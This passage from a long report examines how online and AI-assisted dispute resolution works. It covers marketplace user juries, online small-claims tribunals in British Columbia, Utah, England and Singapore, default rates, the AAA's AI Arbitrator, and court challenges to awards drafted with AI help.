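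It is also not known whether experience reduces automation bias. Taobao's experienced jurors were less inclined to favour their own side of the market, but they never saw a machine's suggestion, and they voted without seeing the first five votes. An experienced staff member who sees the software's suggestion before ruling is in a different position. To stay close to the conditions Kwan and colleagues studied, the marketplace would have to hide the suggestion until the staff member had ruled.

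Taobao's jurors gained most of their experience on ordinary cases. If software settles all of those, new staff will start on the hard ones without that experience. They could practice on the sample of cases that agents rule on to check the software.

### The juries since 2018

Taobao's sellers remained dissatisfied, though the appeal figures had barely reflected their anger. In January 2018, after complaints that included bias towards buyers, the department responsible for transaction disputes cut the number it sent to the jury by more than half, and in February it stopped sending them. Liu nevertheless describes the jury as widely used on Taobao by 2020, and Lin wrote in 2025 that Taobao's dispute systems still worked broadly as they had in 2021, with a jury as one possible last stage for buyers and sellers. It is unclear when, or how fully, transaction disputes returned to the jury.

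User juries have been most successful at Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, where 17 users vote and nine votes win. In 2018 its juries were handling thousands of disputes a day, more than half of the total. Users have complained that jurors vote hastily without reading the evidence. But jurors can see the running tally only after they vote, so it can't influence their decision.

Other user juries had narrower jobs. eBay India's jury, which ran from 2008 to 2011, heard only sellers' complaints about reviews. It recruited jurors by invitation and struggled to find enough. The food-delivery company Meituan began asking users to judge disputed reviews in 2020, but there is little public information about the scheme since then. Xianghubao, an Alibaba health-cost sharing plan that closed in 2022, let members vote on refused claims and required at least 1,000 votes. It gave jurors the investigator's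 opinion along with the evidence, so they started from a proposed answer, much like a person reviewing a decision made by software.

Xianyu has so far used AI mainly to help people buy and sell. In June 2026 the company was testing one assistant that questions sellers for buyers and another that writes listings and handles orders, according to the Chinese technology news report *闲鱼内测两大AI助手“鱼买买”“鱼卖卖”，丁健的AI版图复现* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The AI jurors that Sun and colleagues tested on VerdictBench are a research simulation, and there is no public sign that Taobao, Xianyu or Meituan lets software vote on real disputes.

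In September 2026, the Beijing Internet Court ruled against a collectors' platform that had overruled its user jury, according to DoNews' *平台擅自推翻评判官裁决被判违约* (2026). A man had sold silver coins on the platform, and the buyer asked for a refund while they were in transit. The jury backed the seller by seven votes to one, but the platform refunded the buyer anyway. The court held that the platform had broken its own rules and ordered it to pay the seller the price, postage and interest. DoNews labels the item as AI-generated, so the details need checking against the judgment. If they are right, a platform that wants its staff to be able to reverse a verdict has to say so in its rules before the jury votes.

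## Automating small claims up to the point of decision

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016 as Canada's first online tribunal, automates much of the process before a decision. It leaves the decision to a salaried adjudicator, called a tribunal member, rather than to software or volunteer jurors. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, condominium disputes, some motor-accident claims and a few other kinds of dispute. Small claims make up about two thirds of the cases it closes.

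### Four stages in British Columbia

A claimant starts with the Solution Explorer, a free, anonymous questionnaire on the tribunal's website. It asks simple questions, gives legal information based on the answers, and provides message templates and the right claim form. Senior tribunal members approve its content. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025), people used it 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and only a quarter of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people resolved their disputes on their own. Some surely did, but because the tool is anonymous, the tribunal cannot distinguish them from people who gave up or who used it several times before filing.

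After the claimant files and the respondent answers, the two can negotiate on a private online platform. If that fails, a staff case manager tries to help them agree. The tribunal can turn their agreement into an enforceable order. Except in vehicle-accident claims, it usually refunds their fees if they settle at either stage. If they don't settle, both sides upload their evidence and arguments for a tribunal member, who normally decides from the file but can hold a video hearing. The member's decision is enforceable like a court order.

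Deciding from the file has risks even when a person does it. In 2024 the province's Supreme Court sent a condominium case back to the tribunal. A unit owner claimed that the president of the building's council had authorised alterations, and the tribunal had ruled against the owner without showing that it had considered whether a written procedure could settle that point. In its first response, the owner had also said it made all the alterations, but other evidence pointed to a previous owner. The court held that the tribunal should have asked about the discrepancy. In a second case, a contractor objected that his expert had never got inside the house to inspect a repaired ceiling. The court rejected his challenge because he had not requested an inspection and the tribunal had no duty to order one unprompted.

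So the member has to notice contradictions in the file, but she doesn't have to look for evidence that nobody requested. This matters for the design of the intake form, because if software turns a respondent's first answer into a ticked box marked "admitted", she is less likely to notice that the rest of the file contradicts it.

### What happened to 4,715 small claims

| Outcome, year to March 2025 | Small claims | Share |
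|---|---|---|
| Settled or withdrawn | 2,196 | 47% |
| Final decision by a tribunal member | 1,081 | 23% |
| Default or non-compliance decision | 1,044 | 22% |
| Tribunal refused to resolve the claim | 249 | 5% |
| Outside the tribunal's powers | 145 | 3% |

The 47 per cent in the first row combines withdrawals with recorded agreements, so it can't be read as a settlement rate. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's monthly statistics list the two separately. In one month of 2026, the tribunal closed 548 small claims, of which 232 were withdrawn and only 22 ended in a recorded agreement. The tribunal points out that many claimants withdraw because they have reached a deal, but others may have lost patience or decided that the respondent could never pay. To measure its settlement rate, a tribunal has to ask claimants why they are withdrawing.

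Some may well have lost patience with the wait. The average time to close a case rose from 150 days to 277 in the two years to March 2025, when the average for small claims was 250. New applications of all kinds rose by 13 per cent in the last of those years, to 8,806, and the tribunal blames rising volumes and too few staff. A strike in autumn 2025 then cut October closures to about 55 per cent below normal, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Key Statistics October 2025* (2025). In the 2026 monthly count, 6,735 small claims were open, up from 4,589 in March 2025.

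Automating the early stages has not made the process cheap either. The average dispute costs the tribunal C$2,109, though small claims cost less, and fees cover about 4 per cent of its spending. Most of the money goes on salaries, including those of the 25 case managers who try to get the parties to agree.

Satisfaction is fairly high among people who answer the tribunal's survey. In 2024/25, 80 per cent felt that the tribunal had treated them fairly and 75 per cent would recommend it, but only 51 per cent thought it had handled the dispute in good time. The tribunal received 487 replies to about 11,000 invitations. Applicants made up 71 per cent of those who replied and respondents 20 per cent, so the results give little weight to people who had claims made against them. The monthly surveys are smaller still, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) for August had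 28 responses.

Parties asked the Supreme Court to review 33 of the tribunal's decisions during the year, 18 of them in small claims. Those 18 were fewer than 1% of small-claims decisions, but the low rate is weak evidence of accuracy because seeking a review means going to the Supreme Court over at most C$5,000.

### When the respondent never answers

A respondent who misses the deadline risks a default decision. The claimant must request it and a tribunal member makes it, but the tribunal generally assumes that the absent respondent is liable. Non-compliance decisions, in which a party has broken the tribunal's rules or orders, made up only 8 per cent of default and non-compliance decisions combined, across all types of claim.

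Tribunal members therefore made almost as many default and non-compliance decisions in small claims (1,044) as final decisions (1,081). The first group made up nearly half of the small claims that a person decided, and in those cases the member usually had only one side's account. If the lamp buyer brought her claim to the tribunal and the notice to the seller went to the wrong house, the seller would lose even if he had a good defence.

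He could ask the tribunal to cancel the decision. Members ruled on 83 such requests in 2024/25 and granted 73, generally because the respondent had not received the notice of the claim. The tribunal's rules for delivering notices are more flexible than those of the courts, which helps claimants but makes this mistake more likely. The 73 are probably a minimum, because the tribunal received only about one request for every 13 default or non-compliance decisions, and someone who never received the first notice may not hear of the decision until the claimant tries to collect.

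The tribunal has reduced default and non-compliance decisions from 39 per cent of small claims in 2018/19 to 22 per cent in 2024/25. The figure for one month in 2026 was 35 per cent, but that may reflect which part of the backlog staff had reached.

A court ruling may also change who brings these claims. In August 2026 the province's Court of Appeal held that airline passengers can bring claims for standard flight-disruption compensation to the tribunal and can assign them to third parties (Singh, 2026, *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines*). Airlines are better at answering legal notices than most individuals, but if companies start filing purchased claims in bulk, the tribunal will face the kind of claimant that came to dominate Utah's system.

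### Utah's 14-day deadline

Utah's courts began an online pilot for small claims in West Valley City, near Salt Lake City, in September 2018. The software provides a chat space, document sharing and settlement forms, but it does not propose or decide anything. Under the Utah Supreme Court's *Standing Order No. 13* (2018), the defendant has 14 days after receiving the papers to register online or request a hardship exemption. A human facilitator then helps the two sides negotiate, normally for up to 14 more days. If they can't agree, the court holds a trial within three weeks.

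Missing the registration deadline can hurt a defendant more than a claimant. A claimant who misses it has the case dismissed but can normally file it again, while a defendant can face a default judgment for everything the claimant asked for.

The pilot's first listed objective was to reduce defaults, according to the official evaluation's list, republished by ADRIC, a Canadian dispute-resolution institute. The project's backers also promoted its convenience. *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice?* (Vogt, 2019) quotes Constandinos Himonas, the state Supreme Court justice who led the project, as calling it a "pajama court" that people could use from home at two in the morning.

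The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that had also given the project technical assistance, completed the evaluation in 2020. Its press release, *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (2020), opens with eBay's 60 million disputes and 90 per cent figure, and the question of why courts should not do the same. It reports fewer in-person hearings and a five-week cut in the average time to close most cases, but does not mention the default rate. Speed is a poor substitute for that rate, because a default after 14 days of silence is about the fastest way for a case to end, so the average time falls if more defendants fail to register.

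The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah's Chatroom Justice Program* (2022), which uses journalists' own count of defaults, reports that the default rate in West Valley City rose from about 43 per cent in the two years before the pilot to 59 per cent in the nearly two and a half years after it began. At the old rate, 603 fewer cases would have ended in default. Nearly all of the increase came from claims by businesses, where the rate rose from 46 to 62 per cent, while the rate in claims by individuals stayed at about one in five. Five payday lenders filed 83 per cent of the court's cases.

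This is a before-and-after comparison, and the second period includes the first ten months of the pandemic. A change in the mix of claimants does not explain the rise, since the default rate in one lender's cases rose from 49 to 65 per cent. But in Orem, the only other court with enough data, the rate fell from 51 to 46 per cent. These results suggest that moving online does not raise defaults everywhere, and that it did not lower them in Utah's busiest test.

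Butler, Mauet and colleagues (2020), in *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform*, found that defendants might not register because they had to type a long, case-sensitive web address from a paper summons into a phone. In a practice run, none of the four participants managed it, even after several attempts. The researchers switched to a shorter address for the real test, and several participants still struggled. That test included eight people using the existing system and another eight using a redesigned version, all from the researchers' own households because of the pandemic. Sixteen people are too few to estimate how many defendants failed to register because of the address, but enough to establish that it was a serious obstacle.

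Butler and colleagues also obtained participation data from the courts. Only 36 per cent of defendants logged in, and half of the cases that both sides joined ended in a settlement or a voluntary dismissal. About 18 per cent of all defendants therefore reached a resolution online, but an evaluator who counted only cases with two active parties would report a resolution rate of 50 per cent.

Samantha Thompson, who had fallen behind on a payday loan, was one of the defendants who did not log in. The papers she received gave no date for a hearing, and the warning about registration was in the middle of the third of five pages. Four weeks later she owed $671.42 on the loan and another $324 in the lender's court fees, and the court ordered the lender to take the money from her wages. She did not deny the debt, but she lost the chance to negotiate a payment plan. The lender's owner told The Markup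 that she had agreed to instalments as low as $10 a month with borrowers who did log in.

Butler and colleagues recommended a shorter web address, a QR code and more prominent instructions a year before Thompson received her summons. The official evaluation also advised the courts to consult the usability findings before expanding the system, according to the State Justice Institute's *Utah Pilots ODR in Select Courts for Small Claims Caseload*. The courts changed the summons in February 2022, about 17 months after the study came out, but left the notice about online registration on the third page.

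By March 2026 the system was in 37 courts, and the rest of the state was due to follow by the end of the year. Draft minutes in the Utah Supreme Court's *Ad Hoc Committee on High Volume Case Filings* (2026) describe a bigger problem in the district courts, which handled 81,000 debt-collection cases in a year, separate from small claims. A lawyer on the committee cited a study that put the default rate there in the mid-to-high 80s. Clerks may sign default judgments below an amount that varies by district, after working through a checklist. The committee's chair said the courts would be strained if these cases did not end in default.

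That remark partly explains why defaults persist, since a court that could not cope with full participation has little practical reason to seek it. The committee's proposals in the Utah Supreme Court's *High Volume Case Filings* (2026) include simplified rules that would put a warning about default at the top of the first page, and could give a defendant grounds to set aside the judgment if the warning were missing. One member also suggested using an AI agent to run basic negotiations if the courts cannot find enough mediators. An agent could negotiate with more defendants than a few volunteers can, but only with those who turn up.

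### Online Civil Money Claims in England and Wales

The courts of England and Wales have run a similar service, Online Civil Money Claims, since March 2018. The claimant fills in an online form, the defendant can reply online, and cases that need a ruling go to a judge. The government's *Fact sheet* of April 2025 reports that people without lawyers had filed more than 472,000 claims. A judge's order setting out the next steps took 9.2 weeks on average in 2023, compared with 29 weeks for paper claims.

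Average satisfaction was 95 per cent for claimants and 66 per cent for defendants. Some gap is natural because claimants are asking for money that defendants may have to pay, but even the lower figure covers only defendants who used the service. Mediation did quite well with the people it reached, settling 48 per cent of the 10,250 appointments that the parties attended in 2023. But those settlements, about 4,900 in total, were only a small share of the caseload, which included 105,509 new claims that year.

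Statistics for the county courts as a whole show how often defendants failed to reply, which these headline numbers do not. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* reports 368,000 judgments in April to June 2026, of which 94 per cent, or about 346,000, were by default. Only 12,000 claims went to trial over the same period, according to the Law Gazette. Most of these judgments concern ordinary people and modest sums. The Registry Trust's *Q2 2026 Summary* (2026) records 322,076 new consumer judgments in the quarter, with an average value of about £1,760 and a most common amount of £283.

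These totals include bulk claims by lenders and utilities, so they do not represent the default rate of the online service for individuals. But they show that most judgments involve little decision-making by a judge. When a claim is for a fixed sum and the defendant does not respond in time, the claimant can request judgment, and the court enters it without a judge considering the merits. Courts did this on paper long before they had online forms. Software makes it cheaper and quicker for the claimant to file the claim and request judgment, but the defendant still has to open a letter to learn of the claim.

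### Translation and summaries in Singapore

Singapore has gone further than British Columbia, Utah or England in using generative AI for small claims. Its Small Claims Tribunals mostly hear disputes of up to S$20,000 between consumers and suppliers, and the parties cannot use lawyers.

Rödl & Partner's *Singapore Courts to develop AI program to assist with claims* (2023) describes the original plan, a chatbot-like program that would help people file or defend a claim. The courts developed it with Harvey, an American legal-AI company, to cope with about 10,000 cases a year.

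Later tools do narrower jobs. According to TSMP's *Judge, AI*, the tribunals began translating notices into Chinese, Malay and Tamil in December 2024 and extended the service to witness statements and evidence such as emails in March 2025. In September 2025, the tribunals' magistrates got a tool that summarises case documents before a hearing. The Singapore Judiciary says parties without lawyers have been able to use it since December 2025 to understand both sides' positions and evidence.

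The courts sort possible uses of AI by a traffic-light system. Translation and summaries are green, meaning they only assist, while amber uses need closer human oversight. Green seems too lenient for summaries that magistrates read before the hearing, because a summary that omits a key photograph can affect the result as much as a draft ruling would. A mistranslation can too, for example if it turns "the box was open" into "I opened the box". There appears to be no published evaluation of how often the tools make such mistakes, or of whether magistrates catch them. The courts could test this by giving some magistrates the summary and others only the documents, and comparing which facts each group notices.

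A Singapore judge called a fully AI judge unlikely in the near future, because a judge has to decide "who to believe" and what outcome should follow (Malay Mail, 2025). He also thought future judges might not need to be lawyers, since technology could supply the legal expertise. If he is right, tribunals should save their adjudicators' time for hearing people and weighing their accounts, which is harder when the process is conducted entirely through uploaded documents.

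### China's internet courts and Estonia's "robot judge"

China opened internet courts in Hangzhou in 2017 and in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018 to hear online disputes, such as those over shopping, loans and copyright. The parties file, exchange evidence and attend hearings online. Software helps fill in forms, transcribes hearings and, in some routine cases, drafts the judgment. A judge still issues the judgment and is responsible for it. In guidance from December 2022, the Supreme People's Court told all Chinese courts that AI may assist judges but must not decide in their place.

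The performance figures come from the courts themselves. In a 2019 white paper, the Supreme People's Court reported that the three internet courts had completed 88,401 cases by the end of October that year. The average online hearing took 45 minutes and the average case 38 days, about half the usual time. The court also reported that parties accepted 98 per cent of first-instance judgments, roughly meaning that they did not pursue the case further. These figures are seven years old and do not separate contested cases from those in which the defendant never appeared.

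Estonia has never had an AI judge, although it is the country most often credited with one. The story goes back to a 2019 *Wired* article, which reported that the justice ministry wanted a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000. In February 2022 the ministry published a correction, stating that it was not developing an AI judge to replace human judges in small claims or any other procedure, and that the public sector had never had such a project or ambition. The ministry did want to automate procedural steps where possible, as most of the courts in this section are doing.

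Proposals elsewhere in Europe have been similarly modest. Germany's government introduced a bill in 2025 to let selected local courts test an online procedure for money claims. Judges would still decide the claims. In England, Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice, predicted in 2023 that courts might eventually use AI for some decisions, starting with very minor ones.

### Counting the people who never took part

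A default rate depends heavily on what the court divides by, and courts differ in what they publish.

| Court or tribunal | Defaults as a share of cases | Defaults as a share of decisions or judgments |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, small claims, 2024/25 | 22% of closed cases | 49% |
| West Valley City, Utah, 2018–21 | 59% | not published |
| Orem, Utah, 2019–21 | 46% | not published |
| County courts, England and Wales, April–June 2026 | about 61% of new claims | 94% |

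The British Columbia figures include non-compliance decisions. The 61 per cent for England and Wales is only a rough guide, because it divides the quarter's default judgments by the 571,250 claims that arrived in the same quarter, many of which will end later. Even so, British Columbia could truthfully report either 22 or 49 per cent. The first measure is better for comparing courts, because the second also rises when more contested cases settle.

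An overall default rate can also hide the problem. In West Valley City, the increase came from businesses' claims, which would have been easy to miss in the overall rate. Courts should therefore publish separate default rates for claims filed by individuals and by frequent filers. They should also report how long contested cases take, excluding defaults, and how many defendants opened the online system.

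The number of cancelled defaults is useful but understates how many were wrongly entered, just as appeals miss most wrong refusals in a marketplace. A random check would find more. Suppose a tribunal enters 1,000 defaults a year, picks 100 at random and has staff trace the respondents by phone or in person. If 12 respondents never received the notice, about 120 of the 1,000 probably did not, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from 70 to 200. The staff can also check whether the claimant's documents support the amount of the judgment.

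The designer also chooses what happens when a defendant fails to register. In the other American systems that The Markup examined, the defendant either loses nothing, because the online process is voluntary, or gets an ordinary court date. If she misses that date, the court enters a default judgment, but she will have had a second notice, with a time and place, before anyone takes money from her wages.

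## Having an arbitrator review and sign a machine-drafted award

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has software draft the ruling and a person check it, whereas British Columbia, Utah and England do not use software to make the ruling in a contested small claim. The AAA's AI Arbitrator opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party, documents-only construction cases and now also takes commercial ones, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page.

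### From filing to signature

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers the administrative fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the process. If the respondent refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the case moves to the ordinary procedure if the parties' contract already requires AAA arbitration.

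The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) were at first less clear about what happens when the respondent never answers. The timetable started once the respondent had answered or the deadline had passed. Since February 2026, it starts only if the respondent has agreed to take part. This change keeps out the kind of defendants who account for most defaults in Utah and England. Respondents who agree and then stop responding are less protected, because the case goes ahead without them.

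Each side then uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in these submissions, so neither can search for missing documents.

The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. It then writes an overview of the whole case with a timeline and a list of the main issues. The parties can comment on the overview, and the arbitrator sees their comments. The AI picks the arbitrator from the association's roster, and a party who objects on grounds such as bias gets a different one.

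The parties take no further part until the award is signed. The AI summarizes the key issues, and the arbitrator can edit the summaries. It then writes an analysis of each issue, on which she can give feedback. Finally, it drafts an award with brief reasons, and she may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it. The signed award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback. Either side can then ask her to fix clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but she can't revisit the decision.

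Having the arbitrator review each stage is better than a single check at the end, because she can correct the list of issues before the AI reasons from it. But at every stage she is reacting to text the AI has already written. The rules require her to be diligent and to act in good faith, but not to open the exhibits, or to form her own view before she reads the draft.

The arbitrator's fee also limits how much time she can spend. If the entire $2,500 went to an arbitrator who charges $500 an hour, it would buy five hours, and the association has to deduct its own fees from the same sum. Five hours may be plenty for a dispute over one invoice, but it is very little for a claim with several hundred pages of site records, so the arbitrator would have to rely on the summaries in that case.

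### The draft stays hidden from the parties

The parties see only the award that the arbitrator has signed, not the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* responds to the charge that this is a black box by pointing out that the parties check the summaries first. That check addresses cases where the software misreads a submission, but not errors in the reasoning that follows.

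Suppose a painter claims $30,000 for repainting a stairwell that another firm's crew damaged. His contract requires written notice to "the contractor's representative" within seven days. He emailed the site manager on day five, and a letter among the exhibits names the site manager as that representative. The AI summarises the email and the letter correctly, and the painter confirms the summaries. But the AI fails to connect them when it drafts the award, and it rejects the claim on the ground that the notice went to the wrong person. The painter would have spotted this mistake quickly if he had seen the draft. If the arbitrator misses it, the painter first sees it in a binding award, where it can't be corrected as a clerical error.

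One reason to keep a draft private is that the losing party would use it to argue the case again, which takes time and money. Another is that if the arbitrator changed the result, the new loser would have a grievance because the draft had been in his favour. A compromise would be to show both sides a list of the exhibits and legal authorities the draft relies on, but not its conclusions. The painter would have noticed that the letter was missing from the list.

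A party who suspects that the arbitrator signed the draft award without reviewing it has few ways to find out. By using the process, both sides agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in court. They can ask for copies of the case documents, but the association decides which are privileged or confidential.

### What the association has published about results

Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the association trained the tool on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and then refined it with expert-labelled examples. Past awards show how arbitrators structure a decision, but they are a weaker guide to whether the decision was right, because an award contains only the arbitrator's own account of the evidence. A tool trained on them can repeat the arbitrators' oversights, much as a model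 trained on a marketplace's old rulings would. It is also unclear how well training on construction awards prepares the tool for the commercial disputes it now handles.

The association advertises resolution that is, by its own figures, 20–25 per cent faster and 35–45 per cent cheaper. It had already published the same time saving, and a cost saving of "35% or greater", on 13 October 2025, three weeks before the tool opened, and attributed both to early testing. The tool had not produced its first award by March 2026. The association now calls the figures "early results from the AI Arbitrator", still for construction disputes, but they have barely changed since before the tool opened, so they are best read as a forecast from trials.

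The association also gave a much larger estimate of the time saved in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). It said the tool could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 40 to 50 per cent comparing the low ends and the high ends of the ranges. The rules allow a case to take longer. If the respondent takes the full ten business days to agree, three rounds of submissions take ten days each, and the award takes five, the total is 45 business days, or nine weeks, before counting the feedback stage, any extensions or a counterclaim. Parties can finish in 30 to 45 days only if they file well before their deadlines.

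There appear to be no published figures for the number of cases, the share of drafts that arbitrators changed, or the number of awards that losing parties have challenged in court. In its video *AI Arbitrator: Guardrails and Oversight*, the association says that it evaluates the tool for reliability and bias, but the video's description gives no results. Since the platform handles both the draft and the signed award, the association could easily compare them to calculate an override rate. It should publish that rate and count changes to the outcome separately from changes to the wording.

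### e-Court and the absent debtor

e-Court, a private online arbitration body founded in the Netherlands around 2010, had already used machine-drafted awards on a much larger scale. It handled debt claims in bulk, many of them from health insurers over unpaid premiums. The creditor submitted its claim electronically and software produced the award. Dutch law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, so a human was formally responsible for each decision. The creditor then needed a district court's permission to enforce the award, and the court normally made only a brief check.

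In January 2018, Dutch journalists and an organisation of social counsellors, who advise people with debts, sharply criticised e-Court's system. Debtors had at least a month to choose the ordinary courts instead, but the critics found that many did not know this or had not understood the letter. They also objected that outsiders could not tell who the arbitrators were or how much they checked. e-Court rejected the criticism, but the courts responded by delaying enforcement requests and announcing that they would ask the Supreme Court how closely a judge had to examine such awards. Insurers stopped sending cases, and e-Court's debt business halted.

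The debtor was usually missing, as in Utah's small claims, so an arbitrator who read only the insurer's file had nothing to compare it with. Little of this criticism was about the software's reasoning, because an unpaid premium is an easy claim to decide if the creditor's records are right. But suppose a customer cancelled her policy in March and the insurer failed to record it. The file would show six unpaid months and a reminder for each, and even a conscientious arbitrator with an hour to review it would sign the award.

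### Invented authorities in Québec

Both sides in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* appeared before the arbitrator with lawyers. ARIHQ is an association of private care homes in Québec. One of its members, the Osman Health Centre, wanted about C$1,225,000 in back payments from the public health authority, according to Wolters Kluwer. The authority had refused in 2021. The agreement governing the payments gave the home or the association 90 days to send a notice of disagreement, but the association sent one nearly three years later. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as out of time, without considering whether the authority owed the money.

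His analysis added six citations to those taken from the parties' arguments. According to Gowling WLG, five were to sources that did not exist (three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award), and the sixth was to a real labour tribunal decision that did not support the point.

ARIHQ and the care home asked the Superior Court to annul the award on two grounds. They argued first that it violated public order, because it enforced a contractual deadline shorter than the three-year limitation period in Québec's Civil Code. The court rejected this argument because a judge may not annul an award for an error of law. It added that the arbitrator had made no such error, since a 90-day notice requirement is a valid procedure for making claims and does not change the limitation period.

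The second ground was that the arbitrator had handed part of his job to AI. The court accepted this ground on 22 April 2026 and annulled the award because he had not followed the procedure the parties had agreed to. It inferred from the citations themselves, on the balance of probabilities, that he had used AI. The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

The court gave three reasons why an arbitrator must do this work himself. Parties choose a particular arbitrator for his expertise and experience, and are entitled to his decision. Written reasons show that he has thought about the issues. His deliberations are secret so that the award reflects only his opinion.

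The court thought the arbitrator's main legal conclusion was sound but still threw out the award, because the invented sources were central to his reasoning. According to the translated passage in Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a party could reasonably think that checking them "might have led the arbitrator to reconsider his position". The new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again. An accuracy score for the drafting software would not have answered the court's objection. For anyone designing a hybrid system, this means that a correct result may not be enough to uphold an award if no person reasoned their way to it.

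### Where assistance becomes delegation

The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. They may rely on researchers, clerical staff and translators, and may test ideas on a colleague, but they may not let another person or a machine take over the reasoning and the writing. Even if they do, a judge must consider how serious the defect was and whether it could have affected the result before annulling the award. A single false citation in a footnote would probably not justify annulment.

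By that line alone, the AAA's tool looks like delegation, since it analyses the issues and writes the reasons. But its users consent to this, unlike the care home in the Québec case, which had agreed to a human arbitrator and did not know that he would leave the reasoning to a machine. Parties who use the AI Arbitrator agree in advance that it will make a "preliminary decision", which a person then reviews. Arbitration Matters therefore concludes that a Québec court would have little room to annul an award if the parties had asked for AI to decide.

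Consent also gives the parties less than the Québec court had in mind. They agree to a process in which the AI picks the arbitrator, with no promise about how thorough her review will be. The association's February revision describes her task a little more fully. The 2025 rules had her "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the preliminary decision, and the 2026 rules add "revising as needed". That may reassure a court, but the new wording only allows her to make revisions and doesn't ensure that she will.

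Guidance from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a London-based professional body, is stricter than the AAA's design. It advises arbitrators to avoid giving AI tasks such as legal analysis or applying law to facts if this could influence the decision, and the AI Arbitrator performs those tasks. Both parties' consent to the AI Arbitrator does not make automation bias less likely, though it does offer a possible defence of the design, since the guideline is for arbitrators acting on their own initiative.

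The Québec arbitrator was also unusually easy to catch. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without a glaring sign such as an invented case. In an ordinary award, they probably couldn't. As drafting tools get better at citing real authorities, such signs will disappear, and an award the arbitrator signed without reading will look normal. A court would then need some record of what the arbitrator did, such as which exhibits she opened and what she changed.

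### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

An American court was asked to consider the same problem but did not decide it. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of the video-game company Valve asked a federal court in California to set aside an award that a human AAA arbitrator had made in an ordinary arbitration, before the AI Arbitrator existed. He alleged that the arbitrator had combined claims without consent and had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute. Bloomberg Government reports that the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025. The petition raised no question of federal law, and the amount in dispute was below the $75,000 that federal courts require in cases between citizens of different states.

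The case establishes nothing about AI, although people often cite it as the first of its kind. Its procedural lesson is more useful, because institutions are keenest to automate small disputes, and many of these will fall below the same threshold. The losing party may still be able to go to a state court, if the sum is worth the expense.

Even a challenge that a court agrees to hear may fail. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, notes that US federal law lets judges overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding her powers, and that judges generally cannot review her reasoning. He doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award, so the one that failed in Québec might have been upheld in the United States.

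### Awards with no human arbitrator

At least one company has built an arbitration service in which no person reviews the decision. Whether American courts would enforce the result depends on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which lets a court confirm an award, turning it into a judgment without hearing the dispute again. If a machine's decision is not an "award" under the Act, the winner has to sue for breach of the contract in which both sides promised to obey the decision, and they chose arbitration in large part to avoid such a lawsuit.

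David Evans, a Boston lawyer, argues in *The Silicon Arbiter* (2026) that courts cannot confirm these decisions. The Act does not define "arbitrator", the Supreme Court gives undefined words the meaning they had when Congress passed the law, and in 1925 an arbitrator was a person. The Act also lets courts set an award aside for corruption, partiality or misconduct, and only a person can be guilty of these. If these grounds cannot apply to software, a court would be confirming a decision that it has no real power to review.

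Evans also argues that the parties' consent cannot expand the Act's definition of an arbitrator. Two companies may agree to settle a dispute by flipping a coin, and the agreement may bind them as a contract, but the result is not an arbitral award. Evans reasons from *Hall Street v. Mattel*, in which the Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds for review by agreement.

On the other side, Imre Szalai, a law professor and historian of the Act, emphasises that merchants lobbied for it because they wanted quick, cheap decisions from a process of their own choosing, which AI arbitration provides. Another law professor, Dimitrios Ioannidis, argues that nothing in federal arbitration law prohibits an AI arbitrator, so parties should be free to choose one. Supporters can also argue that the grounds for review fit software well enough, since a system that systematically favours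 contractors over subcontractors is partial in the ways that matter to a subcontractor.

Evans replies that arbitration calls for moral judgment, for example about whether someone acted in good faith, and that AI only simulates this. This is his weakest point, because many documents-only disputes depend on a date or a sum, and human arbitrators do not have to prove that their judgment is genuine. His analogy with *Hall Street* is not strong either, since the Act lists the grounds for review but leaves the choice of arbitrator largely to the parties. His argument from the wording of the Act is much better, and the present Supreme Court is likely to be receptive to it. Amy Schmitz of Ohio State University sees the case for enforcing whatever the parties agreed, but she also calls enforcement questionable if no human signs off.

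Horton takes a middle position. He agrees that the Act covers only decisions by a person, but concludes that each state may therefore decide whether to allow arbitration by machine. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Horton warns that a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law, unless the Supreme Court rules that the Act itself excludes automation.

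Until a court rules, anyone who wants an enforceable award in the United States has a strong reason to keep a human arbitrator. The institution needs her signature, but the time she spends on the case before signing doesn't help it in court, so it has a reason to keep her review short. Evans proposes tests to address this, much like those for meaningful human involvement, and adds that the institution must not discourage her from departing from the draft. If she only checks for obvious errors, he would not call her an arbitrator.

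He concludes that the AAA's tool is acceptable. That is a fair reading of its rules, because they let the arbitrator see the record and rewrite the entire draft. But there is no public evidence on whether, in practice, arbitrators have enough time to do this or whether the association pressures them to accept drafts.

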